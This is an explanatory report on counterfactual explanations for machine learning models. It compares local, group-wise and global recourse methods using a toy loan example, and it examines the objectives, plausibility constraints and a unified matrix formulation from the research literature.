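# Local, group and global counterfactual explanations in one framework

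## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why one per person was not enough

A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have to differ for a machine learning model to give another, desired output. The usual example is a bank telling a loan applicant that the model turned her down at an income of £30,000 and would have approved her at £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions to the people who receive them. They wanted the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. None of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic, which would be difficult even for the small network in their first experiment, which had 941 weights.

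Most models in this literature are classifiers, which take a list of features, such as income and age, and assign a label, such as "approve" or "refuse". The decision boundary is the line or surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would cross it. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small tables of data. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods, used 18 datasets ranging from 178 to 93,888 rows.

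### Three applicants

The later comparisons use a toy lender that gives each applicant an income score and a savings score and approves anyone who reaches 10 on either. On a plot of the two scores, refused applicants fall in the square below 10 on both axes, and the decision boundary is the square's top and right-hand edges. Three applicants fall inside the square. The size of a change is the total number of points added to the two scores.

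| Applicant | Income, savings | Cheapest change | Cost | Position after the change | Change needed on the other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2 | +2 income | 2 | 10, 2 | +8 savings |
| B | 2, 7 | +3 savings | 3 | 2, 10 | +8 income |
| C | 7, 2 | +3 income | 3 | 10, 2 | +8 income is unnecessary; +8 savings |

These are local answers: each fits one person and takes no account of the other two.

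### The objective

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a local answer into an optimisation problem. Given an input x, they look for the changed version x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the trained model, f(x′) is its output for the changed input, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared difference penalizes any gap between the two outputs. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the original and the changed input. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to this distance. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. The procedure resembles training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the model's weights fixed.

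Applicant A shows why λ has to rise. Let approval be 1 and refusal 0. Leaving A at (8, 2) misses the target by 1 and covers no distance, for a total of λ. Moving A to (10, 2) removes the miss and covers a distance of 2, for a total of 2. As long as λ is below 2, the minimum leaves A refused; above 2, the answer is +2 income. For B and C the switch comes at 3. (A real search would work with a smooth output such as a probability of approval, because gradient methods find no slope on a rule that jumps from 0 to 1.)

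The explanation depends heavily on the choice of the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and law school entrance exam score, and asked what changes would bring each student to the average prediction. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the answer for one strong student included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them adds little to the distance. The researchers then used absolute differences, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. With this distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, from 48.0 to 32.4. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences tends to leave most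 features unchanged, which also makes the explanation shorter.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

The objective already contains two criteria, validity and proximity. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired output, and a method's validity is the share of its counterfactuals that are valid. Proximity is how far the counterfactual lies from the original, usually measured as a sum of absolute differences or as a Euclidean distance. Where some changes are harder than others, researchers often replace distance with a cost. For example, *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) converts each feature to its percentile in the data and uses the largest shift as the cost. Moving only income from the 40th to the 60th percentile therefore has a cost of 0.2, whatever currency income is measured in.

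Later work added more conditions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, writes several of them as extra terms or restrictions in the same objective. One is sparsity, which means changing few features. It can conflict with proximity, because changing one feature by 6 points is sparser than changing two features by 2 points each, but the result is farther from the original input.

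Actionability restricts the search to features a person can change. Advice to become ten years younger is useless, however small the distance. If B could not save more, B's shortest route would be +8 income, a distance of 8 instead of 3. Recourse is the ability to obtain the favourable output through such changes. Verma and colleagues add that changing one feature usually changes others, as when a person who earns a new degree also gets older. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out such causal links, arguing that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience.

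The remaining criterion is plausibility: the changed input should look like a real case from the desired class. Suppose the lender's records contain almost no approved applicants with savings below 4. A's counterfactual at (10, 2) is then valid and close but implausible. The nearest plausible alternative is (10, 4), which changes both scores and requires a total change of 4 instead of 2.

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, made this requirement exact. In the notation used above, their problem is

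minimise over x′:  d(x, x′)  subject to  f(x′) = y′  and  p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

where p(x′ | y′) is the estimated density of the desired class at x′, that is, how thickly cases of that class cluster there, and δ is the lowest density that still counts as plausible. To keep the problem tractable they modelled each class as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and approximated the density at any point by its largest single component. The constraint then amounts to landing inside one of several ellipsoids. The procedure solves one problem per ellipsoid and keeps the closest solution.

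The threshold δ is a matter of choice. Artelt and Hammer set it at the median density of the desired class's training examples, which is strict because about half of those real examples would fail it. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) used the first quartile instead.

In every dataset Artelt and Hammer tried, requiring counterfactuals to be plausible moved them farther from the original inputs. With a linear classifier on the Iris flower data, the constraint raised the median log-density from −34.55 to −0.75 and the median distance from 1.80 to 4.06. On the wine data, the distance rose from 5.19 to 49.59. On house prices, the density barely improved, from −39.51 to −38.12, while the distance still nearly doubled. The benefit was easiest to see in images of handwritten digits. With the constraint, most counterfactuals looked like the digit requested, whereas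 without it most still looked like the original digit, although the classifier gave them another label.

They also proved that if a classifier is accurate enough around the point in question, the condition f(x′) = y′ becomes redundant, and all such classifiers share the same plausible counterfactual. A strict density constraint can thus produce an explanation that describes the data well but gives an auditor little information about the particular model.

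Consistent with these tensions, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues found that no method in the CEL benchmark was best on all criteria. Among local methods, those that produced the closest counterfactuals sometimes placed them in regions with little data, and those that produced the most plausible ones did not change the fewest features.

The evidence so far suggests that these criteria track what people value poorly. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 participants to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, including sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. Across all explanations, only one metric, which compares a counterfactual's distance from its predicted class with its distance from the other classes, correlated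 significantly with overall rated quality (r = 0.307). The other correlations were all below 0.1 in size. In the mushroom dataset, participants preferred fewer and smaller changes, while in the obesity dataset they tended to favour explanations that covered more of the features important to the model. The study could reliably detect only large effects within each dataset, and all 85 explanations came from a single generation method, but a metric that could stand in for human judgment should have shown a large effect.

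### Why auditors and developers wanted more

The first paper already showed the limits of explaining one case at a time. In its law school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends, so one that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. They expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

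*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) is aimed at the person who must decide whether a model is fit for service before it is used, rather than at a refused applicant who needs advice afterwards. That person wants to know, for example, whether refused applicants of one race would have to change more than those of another. Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore studied the whole affected population, meaning every instance that receives the unfavourable output. For the toy lender, this is A, B and C together.

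In *Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) doubted that computing a local counterfactual for everyone and summarising the results would scale or stay accurate, because each counterfactual generally takes a lot of computation. They also pointed to growing demand from practitioners for summaries of a model's behaviour as a whole. The argument from computation is the weaker one, because running times depend heavily on the method. In the CEL benchmark, local methods took from under a second to more than 470 seconds. Early global methods were also slow. Ley and colleagues modified AReS, Rawal and Lakkaraju's global framework, and reported that on one credit dataset their version reached within five minutes an accuracy that the original needed over 18 hours to reach.

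Consistency is the more serious problem. Chatzis and colleagues describe aggregates of local actions as "often inconsistent". This could happen because Wachter and colleagues run a separate search for each applicant, starting from several random points that can lead to different solutions. Two nearly identical applicants may therefore receive advice about different features, and a tally of such advice would mix the model's behaviour with random variation in the search. The list of advice also becomes harder to read as it grows. An auditor can easily see that A and C need income and B needs savings, but a list covering thousands of refused applicants would itself need analysis.

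The main methods for explaining more than a single case appeared within a few years. AReS, in 2020, summarised recourse for a population as a short set of if-then rules. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanation Trees*, used a decision tree to sort people into groups and gave each group one action. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, let members of a group move in one shared direction by different amounts. Methods that combine several scales followed from 2024. They include *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), which uses rules, and *Unifying Perspectives*, by Furman and colleagues, which uses a single optimisation problem. The vast majority of studies still address local explanations, according to the literature review in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

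## What distinguishes the three scales

Researchers disagree on which methods count as global. In *GLANCE*, Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues call a small set of actions a global counterfactual explanation, where each action is a fixed set of feature changes. In the CEL benchmark, Furman and colleagues list GLANCE as group-wise and treat it as global only when they restrict it to a single group. They also list T-CREx as group-wise, although the paper that introduced it is titled *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*. They describe AReS as a search for "a single universal fixed change", but Rawal and Lakkaraju designed it to produce rules with different advice for different subgroups.

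Much of the confusion comes from using a single label ("local", "group" or "global") to specify four things: which instances an explanation covers, what those instances share, who grouped them, and whether the explanation concerns the people in a dataset or every input the model could receive.

### The order of the quantifiers

Suppose each of 1,000 refused applicants could obtain approval by changing something. That is a statement about all of them, yet it might take 1,000 different changes to make it true. A single change that worked for all 1,000 would be a much stronger finding. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Let x be an affected instance, a an action, and f(x + a) = 1 the approval that follows it:

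- **Local:** for every x there is an a such that f(x + a) = 1.
- **Global:** there is an a such that, for every x, f(x + a) = 1.
- **Group-wise:** the affected population falls into separate cells, and for every cell there is an a such that, for every x in that cell, f(x + a) = 1.

An action that works for everyone also works within any cell, and an action that works for a cell works for each of its members. The global statement therefore implies the group-wise one, which implies the local one. The reverse implications do not hold if the total change in scores must stay the same. With the toy lender's threshold of 10 on either score, a single action for A, B and C must add at least 3 to both scores or at least 8 to one. The smallest such action is +3 on both, which adds 6 points per applicant and 18 in total. Their separate local actions add 8 points in total. With A and C in one cell and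 B in another, the total is 9 points, from +3 income for A and C and +3 savings for B.

Even the local statement can be false, because some people cannot change a model's decision by any action open to them. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) calls a region of inputs "responsive" if everyone in it has some action that works, and "confined" if nobody does. A proof that a region is responsive covers everyone in it but gives them no common advice, so it is not a global explanation.

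The quantifiers also need a restriction on what can be shared, so that "there is an a" ranges over simple things like fixed actions and not over whole search algorithms. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) deals with models that classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. It defines a global recourse rule as a function that turns any rejected graph into an accepted one. A program that runs a new search for every graph also fits this definition, so any local explainer that always succeeds would count as a global rule. The paper therefore requires the rule to have a form simple enough for experts in the subject to understand. It uses a small collection of accepted graphs and assigns each rejected graph the nearest one. Since simplicity comes in degrees, the line between local and global is partly a matter of judgement.

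### Sharing a change, a direction or a destination

The instructions "raise income by 3", "raise income, each as far as needed" and "reach income 10" all sound like advice for a whole population. The table shows what happens when applicants A (8, 2), B (2, 7) and C (7, 2) follow each one, first with the original lender and then with a second lender that adds the two scores and approves totals of 12 or more. Both lenders refuse all three applicants at their current scores, which total 10, 9 and 9.

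| Advice | What the applicants share | Lender requiring 10 on either score | Lender requiring a total of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 3 | A change | A and C approved, B refused | All approved |
| Raise income, each as far as needed | A direction | A +2, B +8, C +3 | A +2, B +3, C +3 |
| Reach income 10 | A destination | A +2, B +8, C +3 | A +2, B +8, C +3 |

With the original lender, the direction and the destination lead to the same moves, because the income threshold is 10 regardless of savings. With the second lender, the threshold depends on savings, and B needs an income of only 5. If B follows the advice to reach 10, B raises income by five points more than necessary. The fixed change is too small for B at the original lender, but it works for everyone at the second, where A overshoots by only one point.

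The three kinds of advice also leave applicants with different amounts of work. Applicants can follow a fixed change as given. With a destination, they can find the change themselves by subtracting their current values from it. A direction doesn't specify how far to move, so somebody has to query the model to find the distance for each person. Formally, there is a direction d such that for every x there is a magnitude k with f(x + k·d) = 1. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley et al.) defines a global explanation this way, with a global direction and a local magnitude.

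Claiming that people share a destination is almost worthless without a limit on distance, because any approved applicant's profile would serve as a destination for everyone if people could change without limit. Fournier and Medya (2025), who also work with graphs in *COMRECGC*, therefore count an accepted graph as an explanation of a rejected one only if the two lie within a set distance of each other. They also point out a second weakness, that the same counterfactual can require very different changes from different starting points. If the shared destination were the exact point (10, 2), A would add 2 to income and C would add 3, while B would have to gain 8 points of income and give up 5 of savings.

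Fournier and Medya look for shared changes instead, which is harder with graphs than with tables because an instruction to attach a new node to certain existing nodes is ambiguous for a graph that lacks them. They therefore represent each graph as a point in a numerical space and each change as the vector from the rejected graph to the accepted one. Two changes count as shared if their vectors are both close enough to the same central vector. This is looser than sharing a change like "raise income by 3", since the vectors only have to be similar.

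The problem is milder in tabular data, because you can't add a number to a category. An example action from Kavouras and colleagues sets a person's country to the US and adds 2 to their education score, so it specifies a new value for country but a change for education. Rawal and Lakkaraju's rules add a shared starting point. Each rule describes a current state and the state that should replace it, so it applies only to people in that current state.

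### Who draws the groups

The total change required depends on who shares advice with whom. When A and C shared advice and B had separate advice, the total was 9 points. If A and B were customers of one bank branch and C of another, and the bank wanted one piece of advice per branch, A and B would each have to add 2 to income and 3 to savings. With C's 3 points, the total would be 13.

A bank that asks about its branches has a reason to accept the higher figure, and so do auditors who compare men with women, because their questions already define the groups. Rawal and Lakkaraju's AReS lets the user name features such as race or gender for this purpose. If the user names none, AReS builds subgroups from combinations of feature values that often occur together in the data.

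Other methods cluster people first and then look for an explanation for each cluster, or find local explanations first and cluster those. In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman and colleagues object that the result of this two-step procedure depends on the clustering settings, and they choose the groups and the changes together. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for this joint approach more fully in *CohEx*. Their explanations show how much each feature mattered, not what should change, but the same problem arises because a good grouping depends on the explanations, and a group's explanation depends on who is in it. Their algorithm alternates between recomputing the explanations within each group and regrouping until the result stops improving.

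Groups formed in this way can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for, but on their own they are poor evidence of unequal treatment. A method that separates people because they need different changes will produce groups that need different changes by design, so an auditor would still have to check who ended up in each group. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) audits fairness between groups and also identifies subgroups with similar counterfactuals.

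### A sample of people or the whole input space

A bank can test an explanation on the applicants in its records, but the explanation may not hold for applicants the bank has never seen. Lawless and colleagues measured how much the results differ when unseen applicants are also considered. They trained linear classifiers on three datasets and defined regions by characteristics people cannot change, such as a given age and gender. For each region, they first checked whether all the training examples in it had recourse, then used their own method, ReVer, to check the whole region by mathematical optimisation.

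On a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, checking the training examples classified 91.6% of 155 regions as responsive, but ReVer could certify only 54.2%. In the 37.4% that passed the check but were not certified, at least one possible applicant had no recourse, and the sample had missed all such applicants. Testing 100 random points in each region instead of the training examples cut these misses to 12.3% of regions. Samples also produced the opposite error on a dataset for detecting automated Twitter accounts, where they wrongly indicated that nobody had recourse in 20% of regions, though there were only 20 regions.

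These figures count possible people, and one such person is enough to make a region fail. Some may have combinations of features that no real applicant will ever have, in which case the result from the sample was right about people but wrong about the model. The sample may matter more to a lender that knows its customers well, but an outside auditor may not have one. Lawless and colleagues examined a published sentencing tool from Pennsylvania that predicts reoffending from 37 features, without access to the data behind it. They found two groups, defined by age and gender, whose members could never be rated low-risk, whatever their criminal history. So far ReVer handles only linear models, which excludes most of the classifiers that people want explained.

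Some methods, such as T-CREx, involve both kinds of claim. T-CREx divides the entire input space into regions and assigns each a rule, so there is a rule for any applicant. But it uses a finite sample to estimate how often each rule leads to the desired output.

### Published definitions of "global"

| Defined in | What counts as a global explanation | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|
| *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman and colleagues) | One vector added to every instance | The affected instances in the data |
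| *GLOBE-CE* (Ley and colleagues) | One direction, with a magnitude for each instance | The affected instances in the data |
| *GLANCE* (Kavouras and colleagues) | A small set of actions that helps as many people as possible at low cost | The affected instances in the data |
| *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju) | A small set of if-then rules for subgroups | The affected instances in the data |
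| *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* | A reason that holds for a whole class | Every possible input |

The last definition differs from the others. One kind of class-level reason is a combination of feature values that rules out a given decision in every case that has those values. At the original lender, an income of 10 is such a reason against refusal, because the lender refuses nobody with that income, whatever their savings.

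The other definitions work less well in limiting cases. Kavouras and colleagues note that a collection of everybody's local counterfactuals would help everyone, but they reject it as a global explanation because nobody could take it in. They instead cap the number of actions, at four in their experiments. With only three applicants, that cap would still allow all three local counterfactuals. The definition amounts to requiring a set of at most s actions such that, for every x, some action in the set works (in practice, for as many x as possible). This is the group-wise definition, with the cells chosen by the method. It becomes global when s is 1 and local when s equals the number of people. Meng and colleagues similarly describe their own groups as a spectrum from one group to as many groups as samples. On this reading, the CEL benchmark was right to call GLANCE group-wise.

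Such limiting cases also occur with real data, so the scale of an explanation is better judged by the result than by the name of the method. When Furman and colleagues ran their method from *Unifying Perspectives* in its group-wise setting on a dataset of 178 wines, it produced a single group, so the explanation was global.

At the other extreme is a group with one member, such as B's cell in the example above. If the cell is just a list containing B, then "+3 savings" is a local explanation. But methods usually define groups by a description, which can also fit people who are not in the data. Suppose the cell is "savings above 5", and a new applicant D scores 2 for income and 6 for savings. D fits the description, but adding 3 to savings takes D only to 9, and the lender refuses. The global action of +3 on both scores also fails, leaving D at (5, 9). "Reach savings 10" still works because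 it refers to the lender's actual threshold, and "raise savings as far as needed" works if someone finds out how far that is. Fixed changes fitted to a sample are the most likely to fail for new applicants like D, because their size depends on which applicants were in the sample.

### Other meanings of "group counterfactual"

"Group counterfactual explanation" means different things in two neighbouring fields. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, ask whether a model reasons about a person in the same way when the reference point changes. They use a technique that divides a prediction among the input features by comparing the person with a reference point. For each protected group, the reference point is the average of the members who have the same true label as the person. The person's features and the prediction stay fixed, so the explanations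 don't show anyone how to get a different decision. If the importance of the features shifts with the reference group, they treat this as a sign of unfair reasoning and penalise it during training.

In *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis, 2026), the group is a set of people who receive one recommendation together, such as a family choosing a film. The explanation is a set of items from the members' past activity. If they had not watched or rated those items, the film would not have appeared on their list. In this report's terms, this is a local explanation because there is one pooled history and one list to explain, even though the single instance consists of several people. The grouping also raises a fairness problem, because a member may feel singled out if all the items come from their history.

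## One formula for all three scales

In *Unifying Perspectives*, Furman and colleagues write local, group-wise and global explanations as a single matrix equation:

X′ = X₀ + K S D

Each row of X₀ is one affected instance, and the same row of X′ is its counterfactual. Each row of D is a base vector, which describes a change to the features. Each row of S has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the position of the 1 shows which base vector that instance uses. The diagonal of K has one positive number per instance, the magnitude, which sets how far the instance moves along its vector. The paper also uses K for the number of base vectors, so that number is G here. With N instances, K is N × N, S is N × G, and D has G rows and one column per feature.

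For the toy lender that requires 10 on either score, two base vectors are enough. The vector (1, 0) adds a point of income, and (0, 1) adds a point of savings. S assigns A and C to income and B to savings, and K = diag(2, 3, 3).

| Applicant | Row of X₀ | Row of S | Base vector selected | Magnitude in K | Row of K S D | Row of X′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (10, 2) |
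| B | (2, 7) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) | (2, 10) |
| C | (7, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | (10, 2) |

Furman and colleagues keep each magnitude positive by writing it as an exponential, k = exp(h), and searching over h. An instance therefore can't move backwards along its vector, so two instances that need opposite changes need two base vectors.

### The special cases

If G = N and both S and K are identity matrices (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), the equation reduces to X′ = X₀ + D. Each instance then has its own vector, which is the local case. If all the rows of D are also identical, every instance receives the same change, which is the global case. Using one base vector and a column of ones for S would give the same result. Any number of base vectors between 1 and N gives group-wise explanations.

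In the group-wise and global cases, K can be fixed at the identity, so that people share an action, or vary freely, so that they share only a direction, as in GLOBE-CE. The table gives the solution with the smallest change for each setting.

| Setting | Distinct base vectors | Magnitudes for A, B, C | Total points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | (2, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 8 |
| Group-wise, shared action | (3, 0), (0, 3) | 1, 1, 1 | 9 |
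| Group-wise, shared direction | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2, 3, 3 | 8 |
| Global, shared action | (3, 3) | 1, 1, 1 | 18 |
| Global, shared direction | (1, 0) | 2, 8, 3 | 13 |

A search with more base vectors can reproduce any solution that uses fewer by repeating rows, so the lowest possible total never rises as G grows, as long as K is treated the same way. Writing the scales as one equation lets an auditor use the same distance and the same standard of plausibility throughout, and attribute the rise from 8 to 9 to 18 to sharing an action. The ordering is guaranteed only for exact solutions, which a gradient search may miss.

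### The local case and PPCEF

The local case is almost the same as an earlier method, PPCEF, which Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*. Artelt and Hammer had imposed validity and plausibility as strict conditions. PPCEF turns both into penalties, so that an ordinary gradient search can handle them:

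minimise over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · [ max(0.5 + ε − p(y′ | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0) ]

Here p(y′ | x′) is the probability the classifier assigns to the desired class, ε is a small margin, and p(x′ | y′) and δ are the density and its threshold, as before. Each penalty is zero when its condition holds. λ is infinite in theory but set to a large number in practice.

If ε is 0.01, a counterfactual with a 0.30 probability of approval has a validity penalty of 0.21, and one with a probability of 0.51 or more has none. Cross-entropy, the more usual choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it keeps falling until the probability reaches 1. At a weight of 100,000, which Furman and colleagues later used for validity, raising the probability from 0.51 to 0.99 would cut a cross-entropy penalty by about 66,000. The search would accept a counterfactual almost any distance away to get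 that reduction, whereas the margin penalty doesn't reward probabilities above 0.51. For more than two classes, Wielopolski and colleagues replace 0.5 with the highest probability among the other classes, so 0.40 is enough for the desired class if the others have 0.35 and 0.25.

The unified objective keeps these terms, adds them up over all instances, and attaches three more that concern only the sharing of vectors:

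minimise over K, B and D:  distance + λ · validity + λₚ · density + λₛ · row entropy + λₖ · column entropy + λ_d · diversity

B is a table of scores from which the method computes S. In the local case, the vector for instance n appears only in that instance's own distance, validity and density terms. Changing one instance's vector doesn't affect another's terms, so minimising the sum is the same as solving N separate problems. Furman and colleagues set all three sharing weights to zero for this reduction, but only the diversity weight matters, because when S is the identity, every row entropy is zero and the column entropy is constant.

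The code on the *PPCEF* page of the CEL benchmark's library documentation has the same structure as X′ = X₀ + D. It starts a separate shift for each instance at zero, adjusts the shifts by gradient steps while keeping the classifier and density model fixed, and then adds the shifts to the original inputs.

Furman and colleagues call the reduction exact, which is true of the formula but not of the settings. PPCEF uses one weight for both penalties and sets δ at the median density, while the unified experiments weight validity at 100,000 and density at 10,000 and set δ at the first quartile. The two methods can therefore return different counterfactuals. In Furman and colleagues' comparison on the law school data, PPCEF had a validity of 0.95 and the local configuration had 1.00.

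### Estimating density with a normalizing flow

The density penalty needs a model of where the desired class's data lie. Both methods use a normalizing flow, which starts with random numbers z from a simple bell-shaped distribution and passes them through a series of reversible functions until the results resemble the data. Because the functions are reversible, the model can trace any input x back to its starting point z and compute its density:

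log p(x | y) = log p(z) − Σᵢ log |det(∂fᵢ / ∂zᵢ₋₁)|

Each determinant measures how much the function fᵢ stretches or shrinks space around the point. Stretching spreads the same probability over a larger volume, which lowers the density.

For a one-step example, suppose approved applicants' savings follow 6 + 2z, where z comes from a standard bell curve. This function doubles all widths, so the correction halves the density. Savings of 6 correspond to z = 0, where the bell curve has a density of 0.40, so the density at 6 is 0.20. Savings of 10 correspond to z = 2, where the bell curve has a density of 0.054, so the density at 10 is 0.027. A real flow chains together much more flexible functions and takes the class label as an extra input. Training adjusts these functions to make the training data as probable as possible.

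Wielopolski and colleagues chose flows because the mixture of bell-shaped clusters in Artelt and Hammer's method requires the number of clusters in advance, restricts the shape of the distribution, and is hard to apply to data with many features. The drawback is that a gradient search through a flow may stop at an answer that is only better than nearby ones, whereas Artelt and Hammer's approximation led to convex problems, for which a solver can find the best answer. PPCEF's performance also depends on the quality of the flow, according to CEL's documentation.

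The source of the class labels affects what "plausible" means. Wielopolski and colleagues train the flow on the labels in the data. The appendix to *Unifying Perspectives* pairs each training instance with the classifier's prediction, but the formula that follows uses the symbol for the label in the data. If the flow is trained on predictions, a plausible counterfactual resembles the cases this classifier approves, including those it approves by mistake.

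Both papers write the penalty in terms of the density itself, but the example code in the package listing for CEL's *PPCEF* sets a threshold on the log-density. With the weights Furman and colleagues used, a penalty on the raw density would be far larger than every other term on the home-equity credit data and negligible on the handwritten digits. They report average log-densities of 32.72 for the credit data and −93.32 for the digits, which correspond to densities of roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁻⁴¹. (A density can exceed 1 because it is probability per unit of volume.)

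### Learning who belongs together

A gradient search improves a solution through many small changes, so it cannot switch an entry of S from 0 to 1. Furman and colleagues therefore replace S during the search with a matrix P, whose rows contain shares that add up to 1. They compute each row of P from the corresponding row of scores in B with sparsemax, a function that Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016:

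p = the list of non-negative numbers, adding up to 1, that minimises ‖p − b‖²

With two groups, scores of 0.8 and 0.4 give shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If one score exceeds the other by 1 or more, as with 1.5 and 0.3, the shares are exactly 1 and 0. The more common softmax function would turn 1.5 and 0.3 into 0.77 and 0.23, and it never produces an exact zero.

Exact zeros matter because a mixed row undermines the explanation. If A's shares were 0.7 for income and 0.3 for savings, A would move along a blend of the two vectors that other applicants might not share, and would need about 2.9 points in total instead of 2. The row-entropy term discourages mixed rows by adding up −p log p over the groups for each instance. The sum is 0.61 for shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and zero when one group has the entire share.

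Sparsemax may keep an instance in a group it joined early, even if another group's vector later becomes a better fit. Once one share in a row is 1 and the rest are 0, small changes in the scores no longer alter the shares, so the gradient for that row is zero.

The column-entropy term applies the same formula to the groups' shares of the whole population. For the three applicants, it is 1.10 if each has a separate group, 0.64 if A and C are together, and zero if everyone is in one group. Minimising it therefore tends to merge groups. But entropy also depends on how evenly the instances are spread across groups. Two equal groups have an entropy of 0.69, while ten groups, one with 91% of the instances and nine with 1% each, have an entropy of 0.50. A strong penalty can therefore leave several very small groups in place. The six groups in Furman and colleagues' credit application example differed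 greatly in size, although differences among the applicants could also explain that.

Users can also choose the number of groups. In CEL, the group version of PPCEF is called RPPCEF, and the example on CEL's *Group GLOBE-CE* page sets its number of groups to five.

The diversity term keeps the base vectors from becoming near copies of one another. It uses a determinant to measure the volume they span. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they form. It is 1 for the income and savings directions, which are at right angles, and 0 for two identical directions.

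This works when there are few groups, but Furman and colleagues start the automatic search with G = N and keep the base vectors at length 1. In the toy lender's two-dimensional space, three vectors always span zero volume. The wine data have 13 features, so 14 or more base vectors also span zero volume. A determinant that is always zero provides no gradient, and its logarithm is undefined. Going by the published formulas, the term can therefore hardly influence the early search, when the groups are forming. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix would solve this, as would dropping unused vectors before computing the determinant.

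The term did have some effect in the experiments. When Furman and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 1,000, the vectors' average distance from their common centre rose from 0.38 to 4.73. But vectors of length 1 cannot average more than 1 from their centre, so the researchers must have either measured the vectors after scaling or used an implementation that did not match the formulas.

### What a gradient search permits

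Furman and colleagues enforce actionability by setting the gradient to zero before each step for features that cannot change, such as race, and for any change in a forbidden direction, such as a decrease in age. In their credit example, the number of accounts in good standing could only rise, and the share of revolving credit in use could only fall.

The printed formula appears to have its signs reversed. It blocks negative gradients for features that may only increase. But gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a negative gradient raises the feature, and the rule would block increases and allow decreases. The rule works as described only if "gradient" means the step that the search adds.

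Even with the right signs, the rule depends on the direction of the next step and ignores how far the feature already is from its original value. Suppose savings may only rise, and the search takes B from 7 to 12. B needs only 10, but the rule would block the move back from 12 to 10 because it is a decrease. Comparing the feature's value with the original would avoid this.

Furman and colleagues name two other limits of using gradients. The classifier must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the input produce smooth changes in the output, and the method does not support categorical features. They argue that many modern models are differentiable or can be adapted. This defence is weaker for tabular data than for images, because tabular data is commonly modelled with decision-tree ensembles, whose outputs change in jumps.

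Categorical features are a problem for the equation as well as for the search, because moving three times as far towards "married" has no meaning. CEL includes a module that prepares categorical features for normalizing flows and an example notebook for PPCEF, so the software goes beyond the paper's stated limit. The module can help a flow estimate density, but it doesn't make a magnitude in K meaningful for a category.

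### How far the unity goes

*Unifying Perspectives* defines a group-wise explanation as a single shift vector for each subgroup, but its objective also optimises K. Members of a group therefore share a direction and can have different actions, which is a weaker claim than sharing an action. Under this definition, grouping appears to add nothing to the toy lender's total, which is 8 points, the same as for separate local answers, instead of the 9 points for a shared action.

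In the credit example, Furman and colleagues present each group's advice as the mean change in each feature divided by the average magnitude, so a member still needs a personal magnitude from K to act on it. Fixing K at the identity would give every member of a group the same action within the same framework.

Setting K to the identity would also conflict with the rule that base vectors have length 1. That rule is useful when K is free, because without it, doubling a vector and halving its magnitudes would give the same counterfactuals. But with K at the identity, everyone would move by exactly 1, so A would reach an income of at most 9 and the lender would refuse. The equation therefore reduces to the local and global cases only without the length rule. For a shared action, a simple fix is to let K vary but require the same magnitude for everyone who shares a vector.

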